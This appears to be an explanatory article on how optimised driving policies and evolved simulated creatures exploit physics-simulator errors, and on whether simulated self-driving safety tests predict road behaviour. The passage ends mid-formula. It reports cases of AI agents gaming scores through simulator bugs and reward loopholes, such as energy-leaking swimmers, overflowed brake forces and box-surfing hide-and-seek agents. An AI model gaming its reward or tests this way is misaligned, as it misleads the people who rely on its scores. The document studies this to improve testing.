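# Physics-simulator exploits and whether simulated safety tests of self-driving cars predict behaviour on the road

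## What a driving simulator computes and what a simulated safety test claims

A driving simulator is a program that computes what would happen to a car, and what its sensors would record, in a given traffic situation. Developers of self-driving cars rely on simulators because road testing is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, and because nobody can stage the same near miss twice on a public street. The simulator tests the driving policy, the learned program that turns sensor readings into steering, braking and acceleration, or into a planned path that simpler software follows. The American robotaxi operator Waymo (2026) reports that it has driven nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles on real roads and billions of miles in simulation.

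Passing simulated tests shows only that a driving policy did well in a computed world under a particular scoring rule. To conclude that it will also do well on the road, one has to assume that the computed world matches the real one wherever a mismatch could change whether the car crashes, and that the tests cover what the car will meet. The first assumption has sometimes failed outside driving. Since the 1990s, some of the creatures that researchers evolved in physics simulators have scored well through errors in the physics. A simulator exploit is behaviour of this kind, which raises a simulated score by using an error in the simulator and would not work in reality. How far this concern applies to cars depends on what the simulator computes, how the policy acquired its behaviour, and how much weight someone wants to put on the result.

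### One update, step by step

AlpaSim, an open-source simulator from the chipmaker NVIDIA, is easy to follow because its parts run as separate programs. Rubloff describes the loop in *NVIDIA Unveils AlpaSim at CES*. A central program holds the state of the simulated world, which is the position and motion of the car and every other road user. A renderer uses that state to produce the pictures that the car's cameras would record from its current position. The policy receives the pictures and returns a planned path. A small program called the controller converts the path into commands for following it, and a simplified vehicle model works out where those commands take the car. A physics module keeps the car on the ground, and a traffic module moves the other vehicles and the pedestrians. The central program stores the new positions, and the loop repeats.

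A separate module computes the score from the logs, checking for collisions among other things. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the scoring rule they used, with ten updates per simulated second. Their policy came third in a contest that NVIDIA ran on AlpaSim in 2026. A drive scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road, or strays four metres or more sideways from its route corridor. Otherwise it scores min(*p*/0.8, 1), where *p* is the car's progress as a fraction of the human driver's progress in the original recording. A policy that avoids these failures and gets at least 80 per cent as far as the human did therefore earns full marks, even if it nearly hit something.

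Any of these parts can be wrong, and the errors do not always make the policy look safer than it is. AlpaSim's controller puts no penalty on steering, so when a plan requires harder braking than the brakes can deliver, the controller also steers and spins the car. Gao and colleagues saw this in 32 of their 433 test scenes when they passed the policy's raw plan straight through. NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026) lists faults in the scoring module too: false failures for leaving the route corridor, a track that ran without any check for leaving the road, and scenes in which even the human driver's own path could count as a violation. The organisers corrected the corridor failures in October, during the contest, and rescored the existing entries.

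A score can also mislead when the simulator has no fault. Gao and colleagues built on openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model, and ran the original version in a second simulator, HUGSIM, for comparison. The original version had the best no-collision figure of the seven policies they compared, but it completed only about a fifth of its route because it kept stalling. A stationary car would have few collisions on a real road too.

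### Integration, contact and friction

A physics engine cannot follow motion continuously. It advances by a time step, the interval of simulated time between two successive updates of the physics, and at each step it adds a small change:

- new speed = old speed + acceleration × time step
- new position = old position + new speed × time step

This is numerical integration, and it is only approximate, because a real car's speed also changes during the interval. A real car that brakes from 20 metres per second at a steady 5 metres per second squared stops after 40 metres. Under the two lines above, the simulated car stops after 39 metres with a step of a tenth of a second, and after 39.9 metres with a step of a hundredth. Better formulas remove this error, but they all lose accuracy when a force changes abruptly in the middle of a step.

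CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, splits each update into smaller physics steps. CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step* recommends keeping these steps below about 0.017 seconds, and ideally below 0.01. Above 0.01 seconds, a vehicle's simulated speed starts to deviate, and the deviation grows as the steps get longer.

Forces change most abruptly at contact. Because a simulator moves bodies in steps, simulated bodies regularly overlap in ways real solids cannot, and the program has to push them apart. If the push is too weak, they sink into each other, and if it is too strong, it adds spurious energy that throws them apart. A program that checks for contact only at the end of each step can also miss a glancing collision. At 30 metres per second, a car moves three metres in a tenth of a second, which is far enough for the corner of a swerving car to pass through a lamp post. Simulator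 builders often use a general-purpose library to handle contact. MVSim, a simulator for wheeled vehicles, uses Box2D for collision detection, constraints and integration and adds its own wheel model, according to MVSim's *Physics Models*.

Wheels need their own model largely because of friction. A tyre can push against the road with a force of at most μ times the load it carries, where μ, the coefficient of friction, is around 0.8 on dry asphalt and can fall to 0.4 or less in bad weather. The shortest stopping distance from speed *v* is *v*²/(2μ*g*), where *g* is the acceleration of gravity. At 20 metres per second, this distance is about 25 metres for μ = 0.8 and 51 metres for μ = 0.4, so whether the simulated car stops in time can depend on the value of μ that someone entered in a settings file.

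Some simulators leave out tyre grip. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) uses a kinematic bicycle model to move the tested car. The model treats each pair of wheels as one and assumes the car goes exactly where the wheels point. This is a reasonable simplification for ordinary driving, but the model's basic equations also allow a car to take a bend of 50 metres' radius at 30 metres per second. That needs a sideways acceleration of 18 metres per second squared, more than twice what dry asphalt allows.

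The same test can give different results when repeated on the same simulator. Chance et al., in *On Determinism of Game Engines Used for Simulation-Based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, found that paths in CARLA could deviate from their mean by up to 59 centimetres under certain conditions. They regard one centimetre as tolerable for verification, but achieved it only when the computer ran at 75 per cent load or less and each run ended at the first collision. Outside those limits, a car that narrowly passes a test once may fail when the test is repeated.

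### What evolution, reinforcement learning and imitation optimise

An evolutionary method starts with a population of more or less random controllers, runs each one in the simulator, keeps the best scorers, makes slightly altered copies of them and repeats. Only the score guides this process, so if an error in the contact physics earns more points than walking or driving properly, controllers that exploit the error will tend to take over the population.

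Reinforcement learning also works from a score, but it adjusts one policy rather than breeding many. The policy makes trial drives, and the training algorithm makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the goal as maximising the expected value of a total such as *R* = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where each *r* is the reward at one step and γ is a discount factor, usually just under one, that makes later rewards count for less. The reward typically combines progress, comfort and penalties for collisions, with hand-tuned weights. Yang and colleagues warn that the policy can raise this combined reward by exploiting an easy component, without driving better overall.

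Imitation learning trains a policy on recorded pairs of sensor readings and human responses, minimising the average difference between the policy's output and the human's. This needs no simulator, so a policy trained only by imitating human drivers has had no opportunity to learn a simulator's errors. Its weakness is that a small drift from the centre of the lane puts the car in a position that rarely occurs in the recordings, which makes the policy's next output a little worse, and the errors accumulate until the car is off the road.

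Current driving policies tend to combine methods, which makes it harder to tell how much a given policy owes to a simulator. Gao and colleagues took openpilot, which had learned from real driving, let it drive in AlpaSim, and had a teacher program with access to the map work out how to recover from the positions it got into. The policy then imitated the teacher. At no point did it train directly on the AlpaSim score. Its developers, however, chose the training recipe, the hand-written driving rules and the version to submit by their results on the same 433 scenes, and choosing by score is a mild form of what evolution does. (The contest itself ranked entries on private scenes, which is a partial remedy.)

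### Open loop, closed loop and log replay

In open-loop testing, the tester plays back a recorded drive and compares the policy's chosen actions with what the human driver did. The recording stays the same whatever the policy chooses, whereas in closed-loop simulation, such as the AlpaSim cycle above, the policy's actions change what it encounters next. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), a critique of a driving benchmark, grants that open-loop testing takes few resources but objects that it never exposes a policy to the consequences of its own actions.

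The difference is large in practice. In its original form, the popular benchmark NAVSIM has a policy plan once from recorded images, then runs the plan forward for a few seconds without showing the policy anything new. Yang and colleagues count this as open-loop testing with simulated metrics. In a comparison by Gao and colleagues, a policy called DrivoR scored highest on NAVSIM, with 93.7 out of 100, but only 0.349 out of 1 in AlpaSim. Their own policy scored 88.5 on NAVSIM and 0.907 in AlpaSim. Part of that reversal is because they had trained their policy in AlpaSim but ran DrivoR as released. This probably doesn't explain all of it, since *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) also reports a large gap between open-loop and closed-loop results for policies that learned by imitation.

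The other traffic in a closed-loop test does not necessarily react to the tested car. Under log replay, other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does, and Gao and colleagues' AlpaSim results all come from log replay. In an example from NVIDIA, the tested car changes lanes and the vehicle alongside may continue along its recorded path. A replayed car also cannot brake for a tested car that drives more slowly than the human did. In *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), NVIDIA's policy Alpamayo 1.5 had a collision in 6.9 per cent of its 20-second AlpaSim drives, and rear collisions made up 5.3 of those 6.9 points. Replayed traffic would produce that pattern, but so would a policy that brakes for no reason. Gao and colleagues count only the collisions that the tested car caused, which excludes rear collisions that happen because replayed cars cannot brake, but risks excusing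 needless braking by the tested car.

### Four kinds of simulator

CARLA belongs to the oldest family of driving simulators in current use, which takes its graphics and physics from video games. People model the streets by hand, and developers can place any vehicle anywhere, but the images still look like a game. According to *Comfortably Stuck*, the default closed-loop benchmark for policies that drive from camera images is now Bench2Drive, a set of 220 CARLA routes, each centred on one difficult situation.

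nuPlan replays driving logs without rendering images. It moves recorded road users around a map, and in a version with reactive traffic, the other vehicles follow a simple rule for keeping their distance. It can therefore test planning but not a policy that needs camera input, as Cao and colleagues point out.

AlpaSim also starts from recordings, but it reconstructs the scene in three dimensions so that the renderer can draw it from places the recording car never went. This allows resimulation, which is closed-loop testing on recorded drives with camera images altered to match the simulated car's new position. The images get worse as the car departs from the original path, with blur, ghosting and missing objects. NVIDIA released AlpaSim with only about 900 20-second scenes, or about five hours of driving.

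A learned simulator, or world model, is a neural network trained on driving data to generate what the car would see next. One current example, the Waymo World Model, can continue a recording of a real event with generated camera and lidar (laser-ranging) data. In NVIDIA's OmniDreams, ordinary software still tracks positions and draws them as bare lane lines and boxes, and the network generates realistic video from that drawing and its own earlier frames. It generates at least eight frames at a time. In the AlpaSim version, the car is committed to its planned path until the next batch of frames, so the simulated policy reacts later than a real one might.

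### Training, comparing versions and claiming safety

Developers use all of these for training. NVIDIA's *AlpaGym*, for instance, runs a policy in AlpaSim, scores the finished drives and updates the policy by reinforcement learning. A faulty simulator can teach the policy bad habits, but later tests may still catch them, and training a policy in simulation does not in itself imply a claim about how it will drive on the road. The *X-World 1.6* paper (2026), which describes a learned simulator, reports that internal road testers noticed qualitative improvements in a policy after such training. This evidence is weak, but it comes from outside the simulator.

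Comparing versions of a policy requires more of the simulator. It has to rank them correctly, though its crash rates can be wrong. If it halves every policy's crash rate, the safer policy still ranks higher. X-World is also used for a narrow comparison of this kind. The simulation starts shortly before a known failure and hands control to the policy, so that developers can see whether a new version has fixed the failure. A comparison becomes unreliable when a simulator error helps one policy more than another, as happens when one policy exploits the error. Under NVIDIA's contest rules, entrants can be disqualified for trying to exploit the simulator. This deters deliberate cheating but doesn't stop a policy from learning to exploit an error by accident during training.

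A claim about absolute safety, such as "this car will crash less than once in so many million miles", is the hardest to support because the estimated crash rate itself has to be right. The crash rate per mile is a sum over situations, Σ *f*ₛ*q*ₛ, where *f*ₛ is how often situation *s* comes up per mile of real driving and *q*ₛ is the chance that the policy crashes in it. A simulator can estimate *q*ₛ, with whatever error its physics, images and traffic introduce, but *f*ₛ has to come from data on real driving. The estimate also leaves out any situation that nobody thought to simulate, even if it injures many people.

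This is why simulated mileage is a poor measure. Baidu says that its new learned simulator, Apollo World, can generate up to 100,000 kilometres a day, the equivalent of about three years of road testing by one car with a safety driver, according to *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026). The distances may be equal, but whether the simulated kilometres provide as much evidence depends on what happens in them and how faithfully they are simulated.

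Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2007, goes further in an interview with 肖 (2026), *对话图灵奖得主希发基思*. Some American companies advertise ten billion or more simulated miles without an accident, a claim he dismisses as technically meaningless unless they relate those miles to real ones and state the weather, the roads and the vehicle. His more basic objection is that engineers have coverage criteria for conventional software but none for self-driving cars, so they cannot show that their tests include every dangerous situation. Sifakis has a stake in this because he advises a Chinese ride-hailing company that plans its own robotaxis, but his argument holds regardless of who makes it. The objection may even be too strong, since real miles cannot show complete coverage either. Unlike simulated miles, though, real miles present situations at their true frequency, including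 ones nobody would have thought to list.

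## How evolved creatures exploited errors in simulated physics

Most of the evidence that optimisation can find errors in a simulator comes from digital evolution, a field whose researchers breed programs and simulated creatures instead of designing them. Researchers passed on stories about their experiments by word of mouth for years, until *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collected first-hand accounts. In some of these, the score was badly chosen, so creatures could earn it without doing what the researcher wanted. In others, the score was sensible but creatures earned it through a bug. Only the second kind are simulator exploits, but people often group the two together because both produce useless creatures with high scores.

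### Sims's swimmers and jumpers

In the best-known experiment, *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (1994), the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims built creatures from rigid blocks and evolved their bodies together with the control networks that moved their joints. He typically bred 300 at a time, simulated each for about ten seconds and kept the best fifth. For swimming, he switched off gravity, added water-like resistance and scored each creature on its speed.

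Sims's first simulator used the Euler method, the simplest form of numerical integration. According to Lehman and colleagues, it worked well for ordinary movements, but its errors built up when something moved fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, which added energy from no real source and drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Sims scored the jumpers on height. If a jumper knocked two of its own corners together in a certain way, the collision code responded with a huge push that threw it into the air.

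Sims patched both faults, and his creatures went on to evolve paddles, flippers and snake-like bodies that broke no physical law. The system he published estimates integration error and adjusts the time step to match, and it also shortens the step when two bodies would sink too far into each other. Both features are standard practice, but they are also what one would add after watching those swimmers and jumpers. Sims expected evolving creatures to find any bug that leaks energy, even one caused by rounding.

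### Where the free energy comes from

The swimmers' trick is easy to reproduce on paper. The two-line scheme in the previous section moves a body with its new speed. The explicit Euler method uses the old speed instead:

- new position = old position + old speed × time step
- new speed = old speed + acceleration × time step

This makes little difference for a braking car. The car in the previous section stopped after 39 metres with a step of a tenth of a second. It now stops after 41 metres, and the true distance is 40.

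It matters much more for anything that swings back and forth. Take a block on a spring with no friction. Its acceleration is −ω²*x*, where *x* is its distance from the rest position and ω measures how fast it oscillates (ω = 10 per second is about 1.6 swings a second). Its energy is proportional to *v*² + ω²*x*², where *v* is its speed, and in reality this sum never changes. After one explicit Euler step of length *h*, the sum becomes

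(*v* − *h*ω²*x*)² + ω²(*x* + *hv*)² = (1 + ω²*h*²)(*v*² + ω²*x*²)

The cross terms cancel, so every step multiplies the energy by 1 + (ω*h*)², wherever the block is in its swing. With ω = 10 and a step of 0.01 seconds, the energy grows by one per cent per step, compounding a hundred times a second. With ω = 100, it doubles at every step.

| Time step | Energy after one second, ω = 10 | Energy after one second, ω = 100 |
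|---|---|---|
| 0.01 s | 2.7 times the original | about 10³⁰ times |
| 0.001 s | 1.11 times | about 21,000 times |
| 0.0001 s | 1.01 times | 2.7 times |

For small steps, the growth over one second is roughly e raised to the power ω²*h*. Cutting the step to a tenth cuts the exponent to a tenth but takes ten times as much computation. Making the motion ten times faster multiplies the exponent by a hundred, so a creature that twitches faster can easily undo what the programmer gained with a shorter step. Small parts can twitch fast because they are light and can change direction quickly.

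Sims's creatures also had to overcome water drag. If drag removes energy at a rate *c* per second, the long-run factor per step becomes 1 − *ch* + (ω*h*)², and the motion gains energy only when ω²*h* is larger than *c*. With *c* = 1 and a step of 0.01 seconds, motion gains energy when ω is above 10 and loses it, as it should, when ω is lower. A limb driven by a joint is not an ideal spring, so these figures don't describe Sims's creatures exactly, but they show why a programmer could watch ordinary paddling for hours without noticing the error.

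The simplest fix is to go back to the earlier scheme and use the new speed. The block's energy then fluctuates slightly but does not grow, as long as ω*h* stays below 2. A car's body typically bounces on its suspension at an ω of somewhat under 10, while a wheel hops against its tyre at about 60 to 90.

### Soft robots that shrank

Nearly twenty years after Sims, Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots to travel across the ground. The robots were made of small cells, some of which contracted like muscle. To save computing time, the simulator set its time step by a rule of thumb. Bodies with more cells were likely to be less stable, so they got shorter steps.

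That rule made the accuracy of the physics depend on the creature under test. According to Lehman and colleagues, creatures evolved with only a few cells, which gave them a long time step. During one step, their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the program detected any contact. The program then pushed the cells out with a force that real ground would not have supplied, and the creatures moved quickly across the floor by vibrating.

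The arithmetic is the same as for the spring. Suppose a body of mass *m* reaches the ground at speed *v* just as a step ends. The program detects no overlap and applies no force, so the body sinks by *vh* during the next step. If the program treats the ground as a spring of stiffness *k*, the spring then stores ½*k*(*vh*)², while the body still has all its kinetic energy. Writing ω² for *k*/*m*, the total energy has grown by a factor of 1 + (ω*h*)². At ω*h* = 1, the total is twice the energy the body arrived with. If the program computed the rest of the bounce perfectly, the body would leave the ground about 40 per cent faster than it landed.

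To stop this, Cheney's team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size of a creature and recalculated the time step so that bodies sank less into the ground. A shorter time step alone might have worked, but it would have used up the computing time that the rule was meant to save.

In 1999 and early 2000, Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system on a commercial physics engine called MathEngine, mostly with a time step of 0.05 seconds. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* reports that some creatures moved so violently that the engine could not work out consistent forces within a step. Errors accumulated until the creature's body blew apart and its pieces flew off in random directions. As a general safeguard, Taylor and Massey stopped a test if the engine issued too many warnings for a creature or if any of its parts reached an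 implausible speed.

This safeguard works even when nobody knows which bug is responsible, and it would be easy to copy in a driving simulator. But it only catches errors that the engine detects or that produce absurd numbers, so Cheney's vibrating robots might well have passed. Taylor and Massey found a later version of MathEngine much more stable. It and a rival engine, Havok, still had weaknesses, however, and Taylor and Massey thought an evolutionary algorithm would almost inevitably run into them.

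### Controllers that could not change their bodies

The bodies of Sims's and Cheney's creatures could evolve to suit a bug in the simulator, which gave evolution far more ways to find one. A driving policy cannot change its car's design, so cases in which only the controller evolved are closer to driving.

One case involves braking. In 1997 Robert Feldt, a software researcher in Sweden, used evolution to write control programs for a system that brings landing aircraft to a stop. The aircraft catches a cable, and the program sets the brake pressure on the two drums that hold the cable. *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) lists the requirements: the aircraft must stop within 335 metres, the force on the cable must stay below 360 kilonewtons, the pilot must not feel more than 2.8 times the force of gravity, and the pull on the hook must not exceed what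 the airframe can take. Violations add penalty points, so a perfect program scores zero. Feldt ran an existing simulator with a time step of 62.5 milliseconds.

Feldt expected slow progress, but near-perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. When he could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, he began to suspect the simulator. The programs were braking so hard that the force at the hook became too large a number for the computer to store. Lehman and colleagues explain that the number sometimes rolled over to zero, as an old odometer does. The scoring code then scored zero force as a very gentle landing. On a real runway, the same program would have given the aircraft and its pilot an enormous jolt.

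Lehman and colleagues don't say how Feldt fixed the calculation, but the results he published in 1998 look much more believable for a hard problem. He tested 80 evolved programs on 10,000 simulated landings each, and the best failed 392 times and the worst 3,609 times. The clue to the error was a suspiciously good score, and Feldt's firm idea of how hard the task should be helped him notice it. Someone testing a driving policy that is already good has no such clue, because a small improvement from a bug looks like any other small improvement.

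Feldt also called the evaluation environment a "single point of failure". He wanted to evolve several different programs and combine their outputs by majority vote, so that the others would mask any one program's mistakes. This only helps if the programs make different mistakes. Programs that all evolved against the same faulty force calculation might all brake too hard, and voting would not correct the error. Similarly, three driving policies trained in one simulator may all rate a manoeuvre as safe because they share an error.

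In the video game NERO, released in 2005, players train a squad of robots whose controllers evolve during play. Players put up walls so that the robots learn to find a way round. During development, the robots evolved a wiggle that took them straight up the walls and over the top. The wiggle exploited a little-known bug in Torque, the game engine on which the developers had built NERO. After the developers closed the loophole, the robots walked round the walls. Wide use is a weak reason to trust a game engine's physics, including CARLA's, because most users have no reason to rub a character against a wall in thousands of slightly different ways.

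### Hide-and-seek

Reinforcement learning finds the same kind of errors as evolution, which matters because developers do not train driving policies by evolution today. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2020) had two teams of simulated agents play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, a physics engine common in robotics research. The hiders earned +1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers earned the reverse. The agents could move around, grab boxes and ramps, and lock them in place, but they earned no reward for these actions themselves.

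After about 25 million rounds, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. Another 75 million rounds later, the seekers were using ramps to get in. Within 10 million more, the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there. The researchers thought no new strategies would emerge, but after 380 million rounds in total, the seekers were climbing a locked ramp to get on top of a box and "surfing" the box across the floor to the shelter.

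Surfing worked because the researchers had agents move by applying a force directly to themselves, whether or not they were standing on the ground. If an agent gripped the box underneath it while doing this, the box came along. A real robot on top of a box would have to push against something else. The error was in a modelling shortcut that must have looked harmless, whereas Sims's swimmers exploited an error in the engine's arithmetic. Baker and colleagues left the shortcut in place, and the hiders eventually countered by locking all the boxes before building a shelter.

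Other tricks did depend on the engine. Packt Hub, a technology news site, repeats OpenAI's list: hiders abused the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers launched themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* describes the agents as very skilled at exploiting small inaccuracies of this kind. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, says it is "quite often the case" that agents exploit the environment or the physics engine in ways nobody intended.

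Exploits can appear early or late. Feldt's programs found their bug almost immediately, whereas box surfing took hundreds of millions of rounds and appeared long after the experts believed they had seen every strategy. A simulator that has shown no exploits so far may just not have had enough training run against it. Further training can find new exploits, so a clean test result for a policy doesn't carry over to later versions of it.

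### Creatures that broke no physical law

Sims's most famous failure came from his scoring rule, not from an error in the simulated physics. When he first tried to evolve walking, he scored creatures on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Tall, rigid creatures evolved that fell over, and some added a somersault to get further. A tower 20 metres tall that topples around its base moves its centre of mass 10 metres sideways, which averages one metre per second without a single step, and a real tower would do the same. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature collapse and settle before he started measuring.

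Changing the score doesn't always work the first time. Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work with a different simulator, wanted creatures that jump. He first scored them by the highest point their centre of gravity reached. This produced real jumpers, about 15 centimetres tall and able to jump about 7 centimetres, but also some tall towers that stood still. He then scored creatures by how far the block that had started lowest rose above the ground. Some of the new creatures improved on their earlier jumps almost tenfold. When Krcah watched them, he saw long poles with a heavy head, which kicked off, fell head first and swung the foot of the pole high into the air.

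Taylor and Massey ran into the same trouble with swimmers. Some pushed once at the start and coasted, while others started folded up and unfolded in one direction, which shifted their centre of mass without their going anywhere. The researchers could lengthen the test to favour continuous swimming, but they could never be sure that a creature would keep swimming after the test ended. Similarly, a driving policy that does well in a 20-second scene may have put the car on course for a crash in the 21st second.

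If a behaviour would earn the same score in the real world, the fault is in the scoring, not the physics. This is true of Sims's falling towers and the openpilot model that avoided collisions by stalling. It is also true of the hiders in hide-and-seek that, in rare cases, took a box and ran away with it forever, until the researchers introduced a penalty for leaving the play area. The twitching swimmers, the vibrating soft robots and Feldt's braking programs exploited physics errors, and would all fail in reality.

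Physics errors and bad scoring rules need different checks. Comparing the simulator with a real vehicle can expose a physics error, but it will never expose a bad scoring rule, because the vehicle behaves the same way in both. Someone has to look at what the policy did and decide whether it was good driving. Improving the scoring rule, in turn, won't help if the simulated brakes are too strong. Many of the stories that circulate as evidence against simulators are about scoring. They are good reasons to distrust a safety metric, but they are not evidence about whether the physics is right.

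### How far to trust the record

Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists, received 90 and published 32, which they describe as "greatest hits". There is little reason to doubt the accounts, because they come from the people involved and were fact-checked. But they cannot be used to estimate how common exploits are, because nobody knows how many evolutionary experiments ran without one, and people do not write in to report that nothing strange occurred. Lehman and colleagues leave that question to future surveys.

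Other biases make the collection undercount exploits. Researchers usually fix the bug, rerun the experiment and publish only the final version, so many exploits are never published. More importantly, the collection can only include exploits that somebody noticed. A creature that shoots into the air is hard to miss, but if a rounding error made one walk three per cent faster, researchers would probably have reported it as a good walker.

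The best evidence of how often evolved or trained agents exploit simulator errors is the judgement of people who did this work. Sims thought such exploitation was inevitable, Taylor and Massey thought it was almost inevitable, and OpenAI reported that it was quite common. These are impressions rather than counts, and they all come from people who had just been surprised. Still, they cover three physics engines, two training methods and some 25 years, so the problem was probably not peculiar to one badly written simulator.

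Repairs did not always stop the exploits. William Punch, a computer scientist, worked with physicists who wanted to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms and had a well-tested model of the forces between them. The evolutionary algorithm produced a solution with all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists patched their model, but the next solution broke another physical law, and they gave up on the collaboration. In most of the other cases, a few patches were enough to produce useful behaviour. The difference may depend partly on how much of the model's range people had needed before. A force model that is accurate for real molecules can give nonsensical results for arrangements that never occur in nature, which an optimiser may still try.

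Two other experiments in the collection complicate the contrast between simulation and reality. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a physical chip to tell two signals apart. It worked perfectly, but only at the temperature of his laboratory and by relying on quirks of that particular chip. Evolution can therefore exploit quirks of real hardware too, if all the testing happens on one piece of hardware under one set of conditions. Antoine Cully and colleagues evolved a large repertoire of gaits for a six-legged robot in simulation, and the real robot used them to recover from a broken leg in under two minutes. Optimising in a simulator can therefore produce something useful, although the robot also needed real-world trials to pick a gait that worked.

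The more extreme exploits are less likely in simulated driving tests. A driving policy has a fixed body and only a few controls, which limits what it can do to the physics. Simulated drives can also resemble normal driving, where the vehicle model has been checked most. Such exploits are still possible, since Feldt's programs exploited their simulator while controlling only brake pressure.

The more serious difference is in how people would discover an exploit. People noticed nearly all the recorded exploits because a score was implausibly good or because the creature's behaviour looked ridiculous. Lehman and colleagues therefore advise researchers to look at their simulated solutions regularly. That advice is sound for self-driving cars but offers only weak protection, since a policy that has learned to brake two metres late because the simulated tyres grip slightly too well would look like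 a confident driver on video.

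## When a simulator error inflates a safety score

The evolved swimmers and braking programs show that optimisation can find an error in a simulator and exploit it, but not that this has happened to any particular driving policy. For an exploit to inflate a policy's safety score, four conditions have to hold:

- The policy can reach the error, because something it can do puts the simulated car in a situation that the simulator gets wrong.
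- The error raises the score instead of lowering it.
- A training algorithm, or developers choosing between versions, selected the policy on this simulator's score.
- The scoring rule counts the result as good driving.

The swimmers met all four conditions. If a driving policy misses even one, an exploit probably doesn't explain its high score, although the score can still be wrong for ordinary reasons.

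### Errors within reach

Even when the car's body is fixed, a driving policy can run into errors in the tyre model by braking hard, in the traffic model by cutting in, and in the renderer by leaving the recorded path. PilotNet's developers, who built a driving network, had trouble with simulated images. How many errors a policy can reach depends on the kind of simulator. Equations for a car's motion usually hold over a fairly wide range of speeds and steering angles, but a learned simulator is reliable only in situations close to its training data, and a policy can leave those quickly.

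*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) measured how far policies stray from a simulator's training data. The auditors rebuilt a learned simulator of a four-legged robot, ANYmal D, from 10,000 rows of recorded walking. The simulator accurately predicted recordings it had not seen, which is the usual test of such a model. The test was sound, but it did not cover the conditions reached by the walking policies that the auditors then trained in the simulator. The policies that failed had reached states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of the original developers' policy. The recordings contained only 21 different velocity commands, and just 12.8 per cent of the commands in policy training lay near one of them.

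### Errors that raise the score

Simulator errors can raise or lower a policy's safety score. The score rises if tyres grip too well, simulated drivers give way too readily, or the collision check misses a glancing contact. It falls if tyres slip too easily, replayed cars cannot brake, or the AlpaSim controller fault spins the car.

A policy that was not trained in the simulator will encounter some mixture of these errors when it is run there once, and there is no general reason to expect them to favour it. Training in the simulator changes the mixture. If the simulated car spins whenever the policy brakes hard, the policy learns to brake gently. If late braking always works because the simulated tyres have too much grip, it learns to brake late. By the end of training, the policy tends to avoid errors that lower its score and keep using those that raise it.

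### Selection on the simulator's score

Selection can be strong, weak or absent, and it is strong in reinforcement learning. *X-World 1.6* describes RoXDrive, a public research method that keeps a learned simulator frozen while it updates the driving policy with rewards for safety, progress, comfort and staying centred. Freezing the simulator keeps training stable, but any error in it remains unchanged throughout the policy's training. X-World itself is used for both training and evaluation. According to the survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a model that trains a policy "cannot by itself certify it", because the policy has trained on the same errors that an audit would need to find.

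Selection is weaker when developers train a policy on recorded driving and then choose a version by its simulated score, as Gao and colleagues did. Public benchmarks add selection that no single team controls, because researchers publish the methods that score well and drop the rest. *LaWanle* (2026), a study of why driving models fail at simple turns, excludes CARLA's closed-loop benchmarks on the grounds that game-like images and a few scripted scenes let a policy overfit to the simulator.

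This condition is the easiest of the four to check because it concerns the policy's history rather than the simulator's physics. The developers know which simulator they trained on and how many versions they tried, even when nobody knows where the simulator is wrong.

### Errors that the scoring misses

The walking robots also illustrate the last condition. None of the 10,000 recorded rows contained a fall, so the part of the network that predicts the end of an episode had no example to learn from. In the simulators with a single prediction network, the policies fell in at most 0.2 per cent of 512 imagined episodes, or about one. When the auditors ran the same policies with physics in place of the network, they fell in all 80 episodes. Even when the auditors gave these simulators the true history of a robot that would fall within 0.2 seconds, the simulators predicted the fall in no more than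 12 per cent of cases. A score based on simulated falls could not have detected the problem, because the simulators hardly ever produced falls.

The auditors also rebuilt the simulator with five prediction heads, which give several forecasts instead of one. One of the two resulting policies stood still and the other fell in every episode, so training still failed. But this simulator predicted a fall in every episode by about step 17, so anyone who looked at the score would have known something was wrong.

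Recorded driving has the same gap, since a fleet collects far more ordinary miles than crashes. A conventional simulator checks for collisions using geometry, so it doesn't need examples of crashes. The check will still pass a car that stops half a metre short of a pedestrian only because its simulated tyres grip slightly too well. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), another survey, recommends looking for exploits of visual artefacts, reward loopholes, invented contacts and errors about when an episode should end. It describes training a policy inside the model as the strictest test of the model's reliability. According to the survey, a model that fails this test may still be good enough to rank policies over short periods, but unattended training in it is unsafe.

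### Simulation optimisation bias

The upward push from selection has a name and a formula. Robotics researchers Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call it simulation optimisation bias. Let θ stand for a policy and ξ for a simulator's settings, such as masses, friction coefficients and delays. *J*(θ, ξ) is the policy's average score in that simulator. Nobody knows the correct settings, so Muratore and colleagues treat them as a random draw from a range of plausible ones. They define a policy's true quality, *J*(θ), as its average score over the whole range. Training can only use a limited number of simulators, *n*, so it maximises the average score over those:

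*Ĵ*ₙ(θ) = (1/*n*) × [*J*(θ, ξ₁) + … + *J*(θ, ξₙ)]

The bias is then

E[max *Ĵ*ₙ(θ)] − max *J*(θ)

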